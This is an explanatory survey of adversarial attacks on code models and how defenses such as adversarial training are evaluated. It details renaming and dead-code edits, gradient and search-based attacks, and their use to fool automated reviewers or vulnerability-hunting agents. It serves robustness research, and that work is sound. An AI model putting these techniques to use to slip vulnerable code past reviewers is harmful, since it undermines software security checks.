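# Adaptive and stronger attacks for evaluating defenses of code models

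## Attacks on code models and what a robustness figure means

A code model is a neural network that takes source code as input or produces it. Programmers use these models to search large code bases, complete unfinished functions, summarize code and look for security holes. They range from small networks with a single job to large language models that work through whole repositories as agents. *Security of Language Models for Code* (Chen, Sun and colleagues, 2024) reviews 68 papers on attacking and defending code models. Much of that work concerns adversarial examples, which are programs edited to make the model's output wrong without changing what the programs do. Researchers have proposed many defenses, and they usually report a percentage as evidence that a defense works. The strength of that evidence depends on which edits the attacker could make and how thoroughly the attacker searched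 them.

*Adversarial Examples for Models of Code* (Yefet, Alon and Yahav, 2019) shows that edits that don't change what a function does can mislead code2vec, a model that predicts a function's name from its body. Given a short Java function that sorts an array of integers, code2vec predicted "sort" with 98.54% confidence. Renaming the variable `array` to `ttypes` changed the prediction to "contains", with 99.97% confidence. Adding an unused integer variable, `upperhexdigits`, to the original function changed it to "escape", with 100% confidence.

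The same attack can do more harm than giving a sorting function the wrong name. Yefet and colleagues also attacked a model that fills a blank in C# code with the right variable. The model correctly chose the field `DestinationType` until they renamed a local variable in a different method to `scsqbhj`. It then chose `SourceType`, which has the same type, so the program still compiles but now contains a bug. A malicious contributor could try a similar edit to get a vulnerable function past an automated reviewer.

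Newer models are less brittle than code2vec, but not immune. *Combining Static Code Analysis and Large Language Models Improves Correctness and Performance* (2026) gave identifiers random names, and language models still recognized most of the algorithms. Misleading names do more damage than this result might suggest. In *On the Lexical Superstition of Large Language Models for Code Comprehension*, Shen, Xi and colleagues (2026) used names borrowed from unrelated programs and found that model outputs often drifted toward what those names suggested. Most of the models they tested, such as GPT-3.5-turbo and GPT-4o-mini, are now old.

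*Natural Code Transformation Confuses Agents in Vulnerability Analysis* (Zhu, Bhaskar and colleagues, 2026) provides better evidence on current systems. It uses the attack defensively, rewriting code to slow down hostile agents that hunt for vulnerabilities. GPT-5.6 Sol, running in OpenAI's coding agent Codex, succeeded on 63.3% of attempts with the original code, 45.0% after standard edits such as renaming and adding dead code, and 36.8% after refactorings modeled on real commit histories. Zhu and colleagues had picked tasks that this agent could solve given enough effort, so the 63.3% doesn't measure its general skill. The relevant result is the drop, which is large for a frontier model.

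### Edits that preserve behavior

A semantics-preserving transformation is an edit that leaves a program's behavior unchanged. Attackers of code models mostly rename variables, insert dead code (code that never runs or whose result is never used), or replace a statement with an equivalent one. Equivalent replacements include turning a `while` loop into a `for` loop, or swapping the branches of an `if` and negating its condition.

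Zhang, Li and colleagues (2020) formally defined the requirement in *Generating Adversarial Examples for Holding Robustness of Source Code Processing Models*. An adversarial version of a program must obey all the rules of the language, produce the same output as the original on every legal input, and receive a different label from the model, which had labeled the original correctly. No general procedure can decide whether two programs produce the same output on every input, so attackers rely on edits that appear to preserve behavior by construction, and then on tests.

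An edit that looks safe can still change what a program does. *Programmable Distributions of Semantics-Preserving Variants for Evaluating Code Agents* (Mahmud, Gupta and colleagues, 2026) catalogs 14 such edits for Python repositories and describes how they can go wrong. Swapping the operands of `a + b` is harmless when both are numbers but can change the result when both are strings. Rewriting a `for` loop can introduce calls to the built-in functions `iter` and `next`, which may misbehave if the module defines its own functions with those names. Even a method that is never called can affect behavior, because some programs inspect their own structure while they run. Mahmud and colleagues applied each edit at every possible site in three projects with about 43,000 tests, and every test kept its outcome, which they call evidence, not proof. If an edit does change what a program computes, the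 model may be right to change its answer, and a robustness figure that counts this as a successful attack overstates the model's weakness.

Code also differs from images, where the study of adversarial examples developed. An attacker of an image classifier can shift every pixel by an amount too small to see, and can cap the shift at some size ε. In source code, no name is a tiny step away from `array`, and any change is visible. Researchers therefore limit the number of changes or require them to look natural. Yefet and colleagues allowed one renamed variable or one added declaration. Yang, Shi and colleagues (2022), in *Natural Attack for Pre-trained Models of Code*, required new names to look natural to a programmer. Their attack, ALERT, renamed a variable from `buffer` to `queue`, while an earlier attack had renamed it to `qmp_async_cmd_handler`. Four programmers rated the naturalness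 of ALERT's names at close to 4 on a five-point scale and that of the earlier attack's names at about 2. Requiring natural names makes sense if a person will review the code, but an attacker has no reason to meet that requirement if only a machine will read it.

Because there are no small steps between programs, an attacker also cannot directly follow the gradient, as they could with an image's pixels. A model looks up each name by its position in a vocabulary, and the derivative of its error with respect to that position is zero almost everywhere. The attacker therefore needs another way to choose the next program to try.

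### Threat model, robust accuracy, attack success rate

A defense can be secure only against particular attackers, which the threat model describes. *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* (Carlini, Athalye et al., 2019), a guide to testing defenses, divides the threat model into the attacker's goals, knowledge and capabilities.

An untargeted attack succeeds if the model gives any wrong output, while a targeted attack requires a particular wrong output. Targeted attacks are harder in principle, but Yefet and colleagues reached success rates of up to 89% with them, compared with up to 94% for untargeted attacks.

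A white-box attacker has the model's weights and can compute gradients, while a black-box attacker sees only the model's outputs, which may be bare labels or include confidence scores. Yang, Fan and colleagues (2024), in *A Survey on Adversarial Machine Learning for Code Data*, add a variant in which the attacker trains a substitute model, finds adversarial examples for it, and tries them on the real target. In all these settings, Carlini and colleagues want evaluators to assume that the attacker knows how the defense works. Cryptographers have made the same assumption since the nineteenth century. A defender may keep a small secret, such as random numbers drawn afresh for each input, but should not rely on the method staying secret.

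For code models, an attacker's capabilities are the permitted edits and the search budget, meaning how many edits, candidate names, rounds, restarts and model queries the attack may use. An attack has to stay within the stated limits. If a defense is claimed to withstand only renaming, a successful dead-code attack is useful information for anyone planning to deploy the defense, but it does not refute the claim.

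With a threat model fixed, robustness has an exact meaning. Write Δ(x) for the set of all programs that the attacker may make from program x, including x itself. Let s(x′) be 1 if the model is right on x′ and 0 if it is wrong. Then

robust accuracy = average over test programs x of [ minimum of s(x′) over all x′ in Δ(x) ]

A program counts as correct only if the model gets every permitted version of it right. One bad version is enough to lose it.

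Many papers report the attack success rate instead, which is the share of initially correct predictions that the attack turns wrong. The two are easy to convert if both use the same test programs:

accuracy under attack = clean accuracy × (1 − attack success rate)

Yang and colleagues trained CodeBERT, a 2020 language model for code, to predict whether a C function contains a vulnerability. Its clean accuracy, meaning its accuracy on unedited programs, was 63.76%. The ALERT attack then flipped 53.62% of the correct predictions for functions with at least one local variable to rename. If every test function had one, accuracy under attack would be about 29.6% on a yes-or-no question where random guessing gets 50%. Reporting only that the attack succeeded about half the time would make the damage seem smaller. Papers also use different denominators for success rates, and some count changed output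 tokens rather than programs, so rates from different papers may not be comparable.

Clean accuracy is a poor predictor of robustness. *SoK* (2025), a review of security problems in AI tools for code, compared six large language models and one other network on vulnerability detection and found little correlation between clean accuracy and robustness. Earlier, Zhang and colleagues attacked two classifiers that sort programs by the problem they solve. Their attack changed the prediction in 71.3% of attempts on the classifier with 92.9% clean accuracy, and in 92.1% of attempts on the one with 98.2%.

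### Why an attack gives only an upper bound

Robust accuracy involves a minimum over all of Δ(x), which is too large to search exhaustively. Renaming alone yields about 10²⁰ versions of a function with five variables and 10,000 possible names for each. In practice, an attack tests a few hundred or a few thousand of them.

If an attack finds a version of a program that the model gets wrong, the model is not robust on that program. If it finds none, the model got every version the attack tried right, but its predictions on the rest remain unknown. By convention, which Yefet and colleagues state openly, researchers call the attack a failure when the search runs out of steps. They then count the program as robust, though it may not be. Provided the edits really preserve behavior, this can only overcount robust programs, so accuracy under any attack is an upper bound on true robust accuracy, and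 a better attack can only lower it. A lower bound requires a certificate, which is a proof that no permitted edit up to a stated size changes the prediction.

The bound can be far off. For example, imagine a model that classifies ten programs correctly. Attack A finds adversarial versions of programs 1, 2 and 3, and attack B finds them for programs 3, 4 and 5.

| Program | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 | 9 | 10 | Accuracy |
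|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Under attack A | wrong | wrong | wrong | right | right | right | right | right | right | right | 70% |
| Under attack B | right | right | wrong | wrong | wrong | right | right | right | right | right | 70% |
| Worst case per program | wrong | wrong | wrong | wrong | wrong | right | right | right | right | right | 50% |

A paper that used either attack alone would report 70% robust accuracy. A paper that used both and quoted the stronger one would also report 70%, and might add that two independent attacks agree. But an attacker who can run A can also run B, and will use whichever works on each program. The model withstands both attacks on only five programs, so its robust accuracy should be reported as 50%. Carlini and colleagues recommend this method, which takes the worst result for each input over all attacks and then averages, instead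 of averaging for each attack and then taking the worst average. Even 50% is an upper bound, because a third attack may succeed on some of programs 6 to 10, where the first two failed.

Random edits are a weak test for the same reason. Carlini and colleagues imagine a system that fails once in a billion cases. A million random trials have just under a 0.1% chance of finding a failure, but an adversary searching for one may find it directly. Mahmud and colleagues knowingly accepted this limit when they applied their 14 edits at random, without feedback from the agents' results, to repositories in which coding agents had to fix a bug. Repair rates fell by up to 6.7 percentage points, and the drop was statistically significant in 6 of 16 combinations of model, agent software and benchmark. They present these figures as lower bounds on the damage, since an adversary with feedback could do at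 least as much.

### How attacks search

Strong attacks differ from weak ones mostly in how they pick the next edit to try. Four methods recur in the literature on code models.

Gradient-guided token choice needs white-box access. The attack of Yefet and colleagues represents a variable's name as a one-hot vector, a list with one slot for every name in the vocabulary, holding a 1 in the slot of the current name and 0 elsewhere. The model's error does have a useful derivative with respect to this vector, and the derivative scores all the possible names at once. For a targeted attack the update is

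v′ = v − η · (gradient of the loss for the attacker's chosen label, with respect to v)

where v is the one-hot vector and η a step size. The result is a mixture of names rather than a name, so the attack picks the name with the largest entry, makes the change, runs the model to see whether the output flipped, and repeats if it did not. An untargeted attack adds the gradient of the loss for the correct label instead. Two settings fix the budget: width, the number of top-ranked names to try in each round, and depth, the number of rounds. Against code2vec a width and depth of 2 were enough. Another network, GNN-FiLM, took a depth of 10 before the attack did about as well.

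Greedy search needs only the model's confidence scores. ALERT first hides each occurrence of a variable and records how far the model's confidence in the correct label falls. It adds up these drops to measure how much the variable matters. It then takes the variables in order of importance, tries the candidate names for each, and keeps the one that lowers confidence the most. Greedy search is quick, but an early choice can rule out a better combination of names later.

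Genetic search keeps a population of renamings, each a list of old names and their replacements. It joins the front of one list to the back of another, occasionally changes an entry at random, and keeps the lists that lower the model's confidence most. ALERT uses genetic search when its greedy stage fails, starting from the best replacements that stage found.

Metropolis-Hastings sampling, which Zhang and colleagues brought to code, proposes a random new name for a random identifier and then decides by chance whether to keep it. If p is the model's confidence in the correct label before the change and p′ its confidence after, the attack accepts the change with probability

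min(1, (1 − p′) / (1 − p))

If confidence falls from 0.90 to 0.80, the ratio is 2 and the attack always accepts the change. If confidence rises to 0.95 instead, the ratio is 0.5 and the attack accepts the change half the time. Accepting some changes that raise confidence lets the search escape local optima.

The choice among these methods can change a robustness figure more than many defenses do. Yang and colleagues ran three searches on the same fine-tuned CodeBERT vulnerability detector, all using the same natural-looking candidate names. Metropolis-Hastings sampling, capped at 100 rounds to save computing time, flipped 35.66% of correct predictions. Greedy search flipped 49.42%, and full ALERT, which adds a genetic stage to greedy search, flipped 53.62%. The share of correct predictions that survived was therefore 64%, 51% or 46%, depending on the search. On GraphCodeBERT, a related model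 trained here to identify who wrote a piece of code, the success rate rose from 32.11% with sampling to 61.47% with full ALERT. The models were undefended and did not change between attacks. If a defended model were tested with sampling and the undefended one with ALERT, a defense that did nothing would appear highly effective.

All four methods depend on a signal from the model, either a gradient or a confidence score. A defense may make that signal useless without removing the adversarial examples, for instance when the model's confidence barely changes until its answer does. This problem, called gradient masking, has misled many people.

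### Adaptive attacks

A static attack is fixed before the defense is built. It is often a saved set of adversarial examples, made against an earlier model, that the evaluator feeds to the defended one. An adaptive attack is designed or optimized against the finished defense, using knowledge of how it works.

The difference matters most for adversarial training, the most common defense for code models, in which developers train the model on edited inputs that raise its error. Yang, Fan and colleagues distinguish adversarial training, where the developer repeatedly searches for the edits that most raise the current model's error, from data augmentation, where the developer adds a fixed batch of adversarial examples to the training data. A model can learn to handle that batch and still fail on new adversarial examples close to it. Testing on similar saved examples will not reveal those failures.

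The demand for adaptive attacks began in image classification, after a series of defenses proved weaker than claimed. In *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security*, Athalye, Carlini and Wagner (2018) examined nine defenses from one year of ICLR, a leading machine learning conference, all presented as able to withstand white-box attackers. Seven relied on what Athalye and colleagues call obfuscated gradients, a form of gradient masking caused by the defense's own design. Some defenses passed the image through a step with no usable derivative, some added randomness, and others used such long computations that gradients vanished or exploded.

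None of this removed the adversarial examples. Athalye and colleagues got past steps without a derivative by running the defense normally in the forward direction and substituting a smooth approximation when they computed the gradient. They handled randomness by averaging the gradient over many draws. They broke six of the seven defenses completely and one partially, staying within the threat model each defense had claimed. The better-performing of the two remaining defenses was plain adversarial training with a strong attack in the training loop. It kept 47% accuracy on a standard image benchmark, and their attacks did not invalidate its original claims.

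Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues (2020) report in *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses* that the share of new defenses with an adaptive evaluation rose from close to zero in 2017 to a third in 2018 and nearly all by 2020. They chose thirteen recent defenses from leading conferences and got around all of them, although almost all the original papers had included adaptive attacks. One of these defenses kept only the largest values in each layer of the network and set the rest to zero, with the stated aim of destroying gradient information.

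Many evaluators had reused an attack that broke another defense without adapting it to the new one. Others had their attack maximize a quantity that does not track misclassification very well, so even a perfect search could have failed. Tramèr and colleagues used existing techniques, and their attacks were simpler than those in the original papers. But they needed a different attack for nearly every kind of defense, and they concluded that designing such attacks cannot be automated. If so, a standard benchmark cannot settle whether a defense is robust.

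The same failure recurred with language models. *The Attacker Moves Second* (Nasr, Carlini and colleagues, 2025) bypassed 12 defenses against jailbreaks and prompt injections. Its attacks had success rates above 90% against most of them, although the original evaluations had found rates near zero for the majority.

If every defense needs its own attack, a reader of someone else's evaluation needs some way to tell whether the attack was any good. Carlini and colleagues offer a list of sanity checks for this. Each states something that must hold, or nearly always holds, when an attack works properly:

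- An iterative attack should beat one that takes a single step.
- Success should rise as the attacker's budget grows, and with no limit on the size of the change it should reach 100%.
- Doubling the number of rounds should make no difference. If success still rises, the search stopped too early.
- White-box attacks should beat black-box attacks, on individual inputs as well as on average.
- Random search should not turn up adversarial examples that the guided search missed.

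A failed check usually points to a faulty attack or to gradient masking. Athalye and colleagues use nearly the same list as warning signs. Passing every check does not prove that a defense is robust, and Carlini and colleagues say that a useless defense could pass them all.

Most of the list applies to code if "budget" means the number of edits or candidate names, but two items need care. An attack with no limit on changes should defeat any image classifier, because it can turn every picture into the same gray square. Semantics-preserving edits to code never change the right answer, however many there are, and renaming variables has no effect on a model that replaces every variable name with a placeholder. So if an attack on a code model levels off below 100% success, the cause may be gradient masking or real robustness, and the curve alone isn't enough to tell which. Comparing white-box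 and black-box attacks is also less informative for code. A gradient is only a guide to which name to try next, so a black-box search that tests names directly can do better even without masking.

Carlini and colleagues warn against testing a defense only with the attack used to train it, and this applies directly to code. Training can tune a model to that one attack, so that the resulting figure overstates its robustness even if the attack was the strongest known beforehand. For code, the obvious way to check for this is to train the model against single edits and then let the attacker chain several, as work on k-adversaries does, where k is the number of edits in the chain.

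## Training against one program edit and testing against five

In *Semantic Robustness of Models of Source Code*, Ramakrishnan, Henkel and colleagues (2020) presented what they call the first adversarial training method for code models, and tested it with a larger edit budget than they used in training. Zhang and colleagues had already added adversarial examples to the training data, which is closer to data augmentation. Ramakrishnan and colleagues wanted to keep searching for harmful edits during training, against the model as it changed. Bielik and Vechev developed a similar defense at about the same time, with a greedy search over a narrower range of edits. The networks in these experiments are now obsolete, but the 2020 work is a good first case because of its larger test budget and its precise description of the attack.

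Ramakrishnan and colleagues gave a network called code2seq the body of a short Java method that searches a list and returns the position of a matching element. The network correctly predicted the method's name, `indexOfTarget`. When they added two logging statements, which print "Begin search" and "Found", it predicted `search` instead.

### The k-adversary

A k-adversary is an attacker who may apply k edits in a row, all drawn from a fixed set. Most edits need a parameter: a renaming needs a new name, and an added print statement needs a text to print. Write q for a complete choice of k edits and their parameters, q(x) for the program they turn x into, and Qᵏ for the set of all such choices. L(w, x, y) is the loss of a model with weights w on program x, whose correct output is y. The attacker wants

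maximum over q in Qᵏ of L(w, q(x), y)

and the developer wants weights that keep this worst case low on average:

minimum over w of { average over (x, y) of [ maximum over q in Qᵏ of L(w, q(x), y) ] }

Ordinary training minimizes the average of L(w, x, y), with no inner maximization. The min-max version comes from image classification, where it is the basis of the adversarial training that withstood attacks by Athalye and colleagues.

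Ramakrishnan and colleagues prove that the inner problem is PSPACE-hard, so nobody can expect to solve it exactly in general. PSPACE-hard means at least as hard as every problem that a computer can solve with memory polynomial in the size of the input. Their proof starts from a problem known to be this hard, which is deciding whether any string is accepted by every finite automaton in a given set. A finite automaton is a simple machine that reads a string one character at a time and accepts or rejects it. The corresponding problem for images is NP-complete, which most computer scientists believe to be easier.

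A hardness proof of this kind applies to the general problem, so it doesn't rule out an exhaustive search in a small case. With eight kinds of edit and k = 5, there are 8⁵ = 32,768 sequences, and an attacker with enough time could try them all. Variable names are a larger obstacle because each one has thousands of possible replacements.

### Leaving holes and filling them

The attack therefore makes the two choices separately. It goes through sequences of edit types and applies each one to the program without choosing names. The result is a program with holes, called a sketch. *Learning from Code and Non-Code Artifacts* (Henkel, 2022), a doctoral thesis with a chapter on this work, gives the example of a Java method that adds its parameter `weight` to a stored value. Renaming the parameter leaves the same hole in both places where `weight` appeared. Adding a print statement leaves another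 hole for the text to be printed.

To fill the holes, the attack puts a temporary placeholder token in each one and computes the gradient of the loss. Using a method adapted from Yefet and colleagues, it then moves each hole's one-hot vector one step in the direction that raises the loss, and fills the hole with the token with the largest entry. Separate holes must get different tokens so that two renamed variables don't get the same name. The attack then runs the model on the finished program. If the loss is higher than for any version so far, it keeps that program and moves on to the next sequence.

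The gradient gives only a linear estimate of how much each token would raise the loss. The estimate measures how well the token's embedding (the list of numbers that represents it in the network) lines up with the direction in which the loss rises. It is reliable for very small changes to the network's input, but replacing one token with another is rarely a small change. Yefet and colleagues compensate by trying several names (the width of the search) over several rounds (its depth). Henkel notes that the k-adversary takes the top-ranked token and stops, which is a search with a width and depth of 1.

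### Two shortcuts in training

Running the full attack on every program in every round of training would take far too long, so Ramakrishnan and colleagues trained with k = 1. For a training set of 150,000 programs and eight possible edits, this meant considering 1.2 million sketches instead of the 4.9 billion required for k = 5. They hoped that a model trained against single edits would also resist longer chains, since researchers had seen training against weak attacks protect image and text models from stronger ones.

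Ramakrishnan and colleagues' other shortcut was to prepare all the sketches before training, so that only the holes remained to be filled during training. Edits apply to a program's syntax tree, but the networks take a different input, such as a sequence of word fragments or a random sample of paths through the tree. Editing during training would therefore mean calling an external program-analysis tool and converting the result at every step.

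Several of the edits pick their location at random, such as which variable to rename or whether a print statement goes at the start or the end. Those locations are fixed once the sketches exist. Training repeats the search for names against the current model but doesn't change where the edits go, so part of the training attack is static.

### Eight edits, two networks, four datasets

The task was to predict a method's name from its body. One of the two networks, seq2seq, processes the program as a sequence of word fragments. The other, code2seq, was designed for code and processes paths through the syntax tree. The two Java datasets (c2s/java-small and csn/java) and two Python datasets (csn/python and sri/py150) each had 20,000 test programs.

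The score is F1, the harmonic mean of precision and recall over the words in the name. If the right name is `indexOfTarget` and the model answers `indexOf`, both predicted words are right but one of the three true words is missing, so F1 is 80 out of 100. Because F1 gives partial credit, F1 under attack is not the share of programs that survive. Like accuracy under attack, it is only an upper bound on the worst-case score. The attack also looks for the highest loss, which doesn't always give the lowest F1.

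Without an attack, the undefended seq2seq and code2seq models scored F1 of 37.8 and 41.4 on c2s/java-small. Each edit, applied alone, lowered these scores by the following number of points.

| Edit | seq2seq, random names | seq2seq, gradient | code2seq, random names | code2seq, gradient |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Add dead code | 4.0 | 7.7 | 1.4 | 2.9 |
| Insert a print statement | 2.7 | 6.1 | 3.8 | 10.2 |
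| Wrap the body in try/catch | 2.5 | 9.4 | 1.4 | 7.8 |
| Rename a field | 2.3 | 5.4 | 2.0 | 2.0 |
| Rename a parameter | 0.3 | 3.0 | 0.3 | 4.7 |
| Rename a local variable | 0.3 | 2.2 | 0.0 | 2.5 |
| Replace `true` or `false` with an equivalent expression | 0.0 | 0.7 | 0.2 | 0.5 |
| Unroll a `while` loop once | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.4 | 0.4 |

The try/catch edit has a single hole to fill, the name of the variable that holds a caught exception. Choosing that name by gradient instead of at random raised the damage to seq2seq from 2.5 points to 9.4. Unrolling a loop leaves no holes to fill, so the gradient makes no difference.

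Inserting a print statement, the most harmful edit for code2seq, doesn't strictly preserve behavior because it adds to the program's output. The method should keep the same name, so the model's new answer is still wrong. But a definition of adversarial examples that requires identical output would exclude this edit and make code2seq look better.

The full one-edit attack does more damage than any single edit in the table because it can use a different edit for each program. On this dataset, it lowered seq2seq's score by 14.5 points, from 37.8 to 23.3, while the most damaging single edit lowered it by 9.4. For code2seq, the losses were 16.8 and 10.2 points. These figures fit the 2020 algorithm, which tries several edits and keeps the most damaging one. Henkel describes the choice of edits as random, but a purely random choice could hardly do more harm than applying the most damaging edit to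 every program.

### What adversarial training gained

Against the same kind of attack as in training, the defense worked well, and much of the benefit carried over to five edits. These are the F1 scores of seq2seq on csn/java:

| Training | No attack | One edit, gradient | Five edits, gradient |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 32.3 | 17.2 | 9.8 |
| Adversarial, one edit | 37.8 | 32.8 | 29.7 |

Under the five-edit attack, the undefended model kept 30% of its clean score and the defended model kept 79%. The defended model also scored 5.5 points higher with no attack, which is welcome because defenses often reduce clean accuracy. But this means 5.5 of the 19.9 points separating the models under the five-edit attack already existed without the attack.

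Henkel compares four ways of training. Augmentation adds one randomly edited copy of each program, made in advance. The two forms of robust training put an attacker into the training objective, and the attacker fills the holes either at random or by gradient. All scores below are F1 under the one-edit gradient attack.

| Network and training | c2s/java-small | csn/java | csn/python | sri/py150 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
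| seq2seq, ordinary | 23.3 | 17.2 | 16.2 | 22.0 |
| seq2seq, augmentation | 27.8 | 21.4 | 20.9 | 24.0 |
| seq2seq, robust, random names | 27.5 | 30.1 | 29.8 | 33.4 |
| seq2seq, robust, gradient | 32.0 | 32.8 | 32.2 | 37.1 |
| code2seq, ordinary | 24.6 | 19.6 | 21.0 | 23.7 |
| code2seq, augmentation | 23.4 | 19.7 | 20.8 | 24.4 |
| code2seq, robust, random names | 28.1 | 23.5 | 22.5 | 26.6 |
| code2seq, robust, gradient | 31.6 | 27.5 | 23.8 | 29.5 |

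Robust training with the gradient did best in all eight cases. Henkel also concludes that either form of robust training beats augmentation. That is almost right, but robust training with random names did slightly worse than augmentation for seq2seq on c2s/java-small, 27.5 against 27.8. On the other three datasets, robust training with random names gave seq2seq at least three quarters of the improvement that the gradient version gave.

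Gradient-based robust training helped code2seq much less than seq2seq, adding 5.9 points on average compared with 13.9, and only 2.8 on csn/python. Under attack, code2seq scored higher than seq2seq on all four datasets without robust training, but lower on all four with it. Henkel had expected code2seq to score higher throughout because it was built for code, and does not explain the reversal.

The pattern was the same under the five-edit attack. Averaged over the datasets, seq2seq lost 21.3 points undefended and 9.4 defended, while code2seq lost 24.1 and 16.7. Henkel says that the defended models retain 56% and 31% more of their original performance, but those percentages measure how much smaller the loss was, since 9.4 is 56% less than 21.3 and 16.7 is 31% less than 24.1.

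### How much the five-edit test tests

Henkel concludes from these results that training against weak attacks is enough to defend against stronger ones. The five-edit attacker is stronger only in the number of edits it makes. It uses the same eight edits that the model saw in training and fills holes with the same single gradient step. This is a fair test of whether the defense fails as soon as several edits are combined, and for seq2seq it mostly didn't. But the test can't show whether the model learned to resist harmful names in general or only the names that this gradient step tends to pick.

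Even as a test of five edits, the search was far from exhaustive. Ramakrishnan and colleagues sampled 10 of the 32,768 possible sequences, or 0.03%. That fraction understates the search's coverage, because the order of the edits often doesn't matter. If it never did, there would be only 792 different combinations, though ten would still be a small sample. If 1% of the sequences would fool the model on some program, ten random draws would miss all of them about 90% of the time, and fifty would miss them about 60% of the time.

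Ramakrishnan and colleagues also tried fifty draws, with the attack otherwise unchanged. F1 for the defended seq2seq model on csn/java fell from 29.7 to 27.4, which increased the loss from the clean score from 8.1 points to 10.4. By the standards of Carlini and colleagues, the search with fewer draws had stopped too early, so 29.7 is best read as an upper bound that was already known to be loose. An attacker allowed five edits may also stop after one, so taking the worse result of the one-edit and five-edit attacks for each program could lower the score again.

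Making more edits also doesn't guarantee a stronger attack if the names are picked at random. Ramakrishnan and colleagues compared 32 models, covering two networks, four datasets and four ways of training. On 20 of the 32, a single edit with a gradient-chosen name did more harm than five edits with random names. The exceptions include the undefended seq2seq model on csn/java, which scored 17.2 after one gradient-chosen edit and 15.9 after five random ones.

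The pattern nearly disappears for the models trained against the gradient attack. The single gradient-chosen edit did more harm than the five random ones on only one of those eight models. Training may have removed the weaknesses that the gradient previously found, or it may have made this one gradient step a poor guide while other harmful names remained. The latter has happened with images, where training some models against one-step attacks made that step misleading but left the models vulnerable to longer searches. The min-max training that held up against Athalye and colleagues' attacks used many steps for each image. Telling the two explanations apart for code would take an attack that tries more names per hole, over more rounds, on the same defended models. The five-edit test adds holes but does not search each one more thoroughly.

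### The conference version

The work appeared at SANER, a software engineering conference, as *Semantic Robustness of Models of Source Code* (Henkel, Ramakrishnan and colleagues, 2022). The 2020 version had the same title but listed the first two authors in the opposite order. The attack tests seem unchanged, since Henkel's thesis from the same year has the same one-edit and five-edit attacks with the same scores. The conference abstract puts more emphasis on comparing networks, reporting that code2seq is harder to make robust than the simpler baseline and has weaknesses that the baseline lacks.

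The additional tests measure ordinary performance on unfamiliar code. Henkel and colleagues tested models trained on one dataset on another in the same language, without any attack. The adversarially trained model did better in seven of eight comparisons. The largest gain was for seq2seq trained on sri/py150 and tested on csn/python, from 20.0 to 31.9, and the one loss was a tenth of a point. Results between languages were mixed. Adversarial training lowered seq2seq's score by about 3 points on average when it went from Java to Python and raised it by about 4 in the other direction. Henkel and colleagues therefore claim a benefit for new data sources but not for new languages. These results make adversarial training more attractive to developers, but the tests don't try any further attacks on the defense.

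Other researchers developed the harder tests. The group had put its code online before publication, and Henkel recalls that by the time the paper came out, others already had papers accepted that used the code to improve on the group's results. Srikant and colleagues, for example, built an attack that uses six of the eight edits and also chooses where in the program to make them.

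## Re-testing adversarial training with better search

Ramakrishnan and colleagues left open whether a model trained by their method would withstand a more careful search for harmful names. In *Generating Adversarial Computer Programs Using Optimized Obfuscations*, Srikant, Liu and colleagues (2021) used a stronger search to attack a model trained the older way. Their attack makes nearly the same edits, but also works out where to make them and searches more carefully for the new names. The defended model did almost as well against this attack as against the one used in its training. Most re-tested defenses have fared worse, although this test allowed only one edit per program.

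### Choosing the place as well as the name

Srikant and colleagues call each place in a program where an edit could go a site. They explain the attack with a small Python function:

```
def foo():
    b = 0
    r = b + 5
```

An attacker who can rename local variables and add print statements can change this code at five sites. These are the variables `b` and `r` and the three places where a print statement could go (before, between and after the two lines). The attacker takes new names and printed words from a vocabulary, which has ten tokens in this example, including `get`, `set`, `hello` and `world`. Renaming `b` to `world` and adding `print("set")` at the end changes the model's prediction from `foo` to `delete`.

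The site vector z records where the attacker makes edits. It has one entry for each position in the program, counting the empty places where a print statement could go. An entry is 1 if the attacker changes that position and 0 if not. The token choices u record what goes there: for each position, u holds a one-hot vector over the vocabulary. The successful edit looks like this:

| Position | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 | 9 | 10 | 11 | 12 |
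|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | `foo` | (print) | `b` | `=` | `0` | (print) | `r` | `=` | `b` | `+` | `5` | (print) |
| z | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Token from u | | | `world` | | | | | | `world` | | | `set` |

If P is the original program, written as a list of one-hot vectors, the edited program is

P′ = (1 − z) · P + z · u

Where z is 0, the original token stays, and where z is 1, the token from u replaces it. The attacker may edit at most k sites. The variable `b` appears twice but is one site, so the example needs k = 2 even though z contains three 1s. (The paper's formula caps the sum of the entries of z at k, which would count `b` twice if taken literally.) Within this limit, the attacker looks for the z and u that most increase the model's loss on P′.

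Earlier attacks fit the same formula. Yefet and colleagues fix z at one variable or one added declaration and search for u. In the version that Srikant and colleagues use for comparison, the k-adversary draws z at random and then optimizes u. *CLAWSAT* (2022), a later paper on training robust code models, says this formulation unified earlier attacks into a single combinatorial optimization problem.

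Optimizing both makes the problem much larger. The small function has about a thousand variants with one or two edited sites, and a computer could try them all. For a function with 20 sites, a vocabulary of 10,000 tokens and k = 5, there are about 10²⁴ variants.

### Searching over blends of programs

Entries of z and u can only be 0 or 1, so an attacker can't move gradually from one program to another. Srikant and colleagues relax this rule by letting the entries take any value between 0 and 1. If z is 0.78 at `b` and u puts all its weight on `world`, the model receives a blend of 22% `b` and 78% `world`. No such program exists, but the network can still process the blend because it converts every token into a list of numbers. The loss now has a useful derivative with respect to every entry of z and u.

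The attack then uses projected gradient descent, a standard method for attacking image classifiers. In each round, it moves all the entries a little in the direction that raises the model's loss, then projects them onto the nearest point that obeys the constraints. Every entry must lie between 0 and 1, the entries of z may add up to at most k, and the token weights at each position must add up to 1.

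Suppose that k is 2 and that a gradient step has left the five sites of the small function with values that add up to 2.6. Because this total exceeds k, the projection subtracts the same amount from each value, here 0.12, and would set any negative result to 0.

| Site | `b` | `r` | Print before | Print between | Print after | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| After the gradient step | 0.90 | 0.30 | 0.20 | 0.40 | 0.80 | 2.60 |
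| After the projection | 0.78 | 0.18 | 0.08 | 0.28 | 0.68 | 2.00 |

To produce a real program, the attack treats the final values as probabilities and samples sites and tokens from them. In this example, it would usually edit `b` and rarely add a print statement at the top. This conversion can weaken the attack, since a blend may fool the model when none of the real programs near it do.

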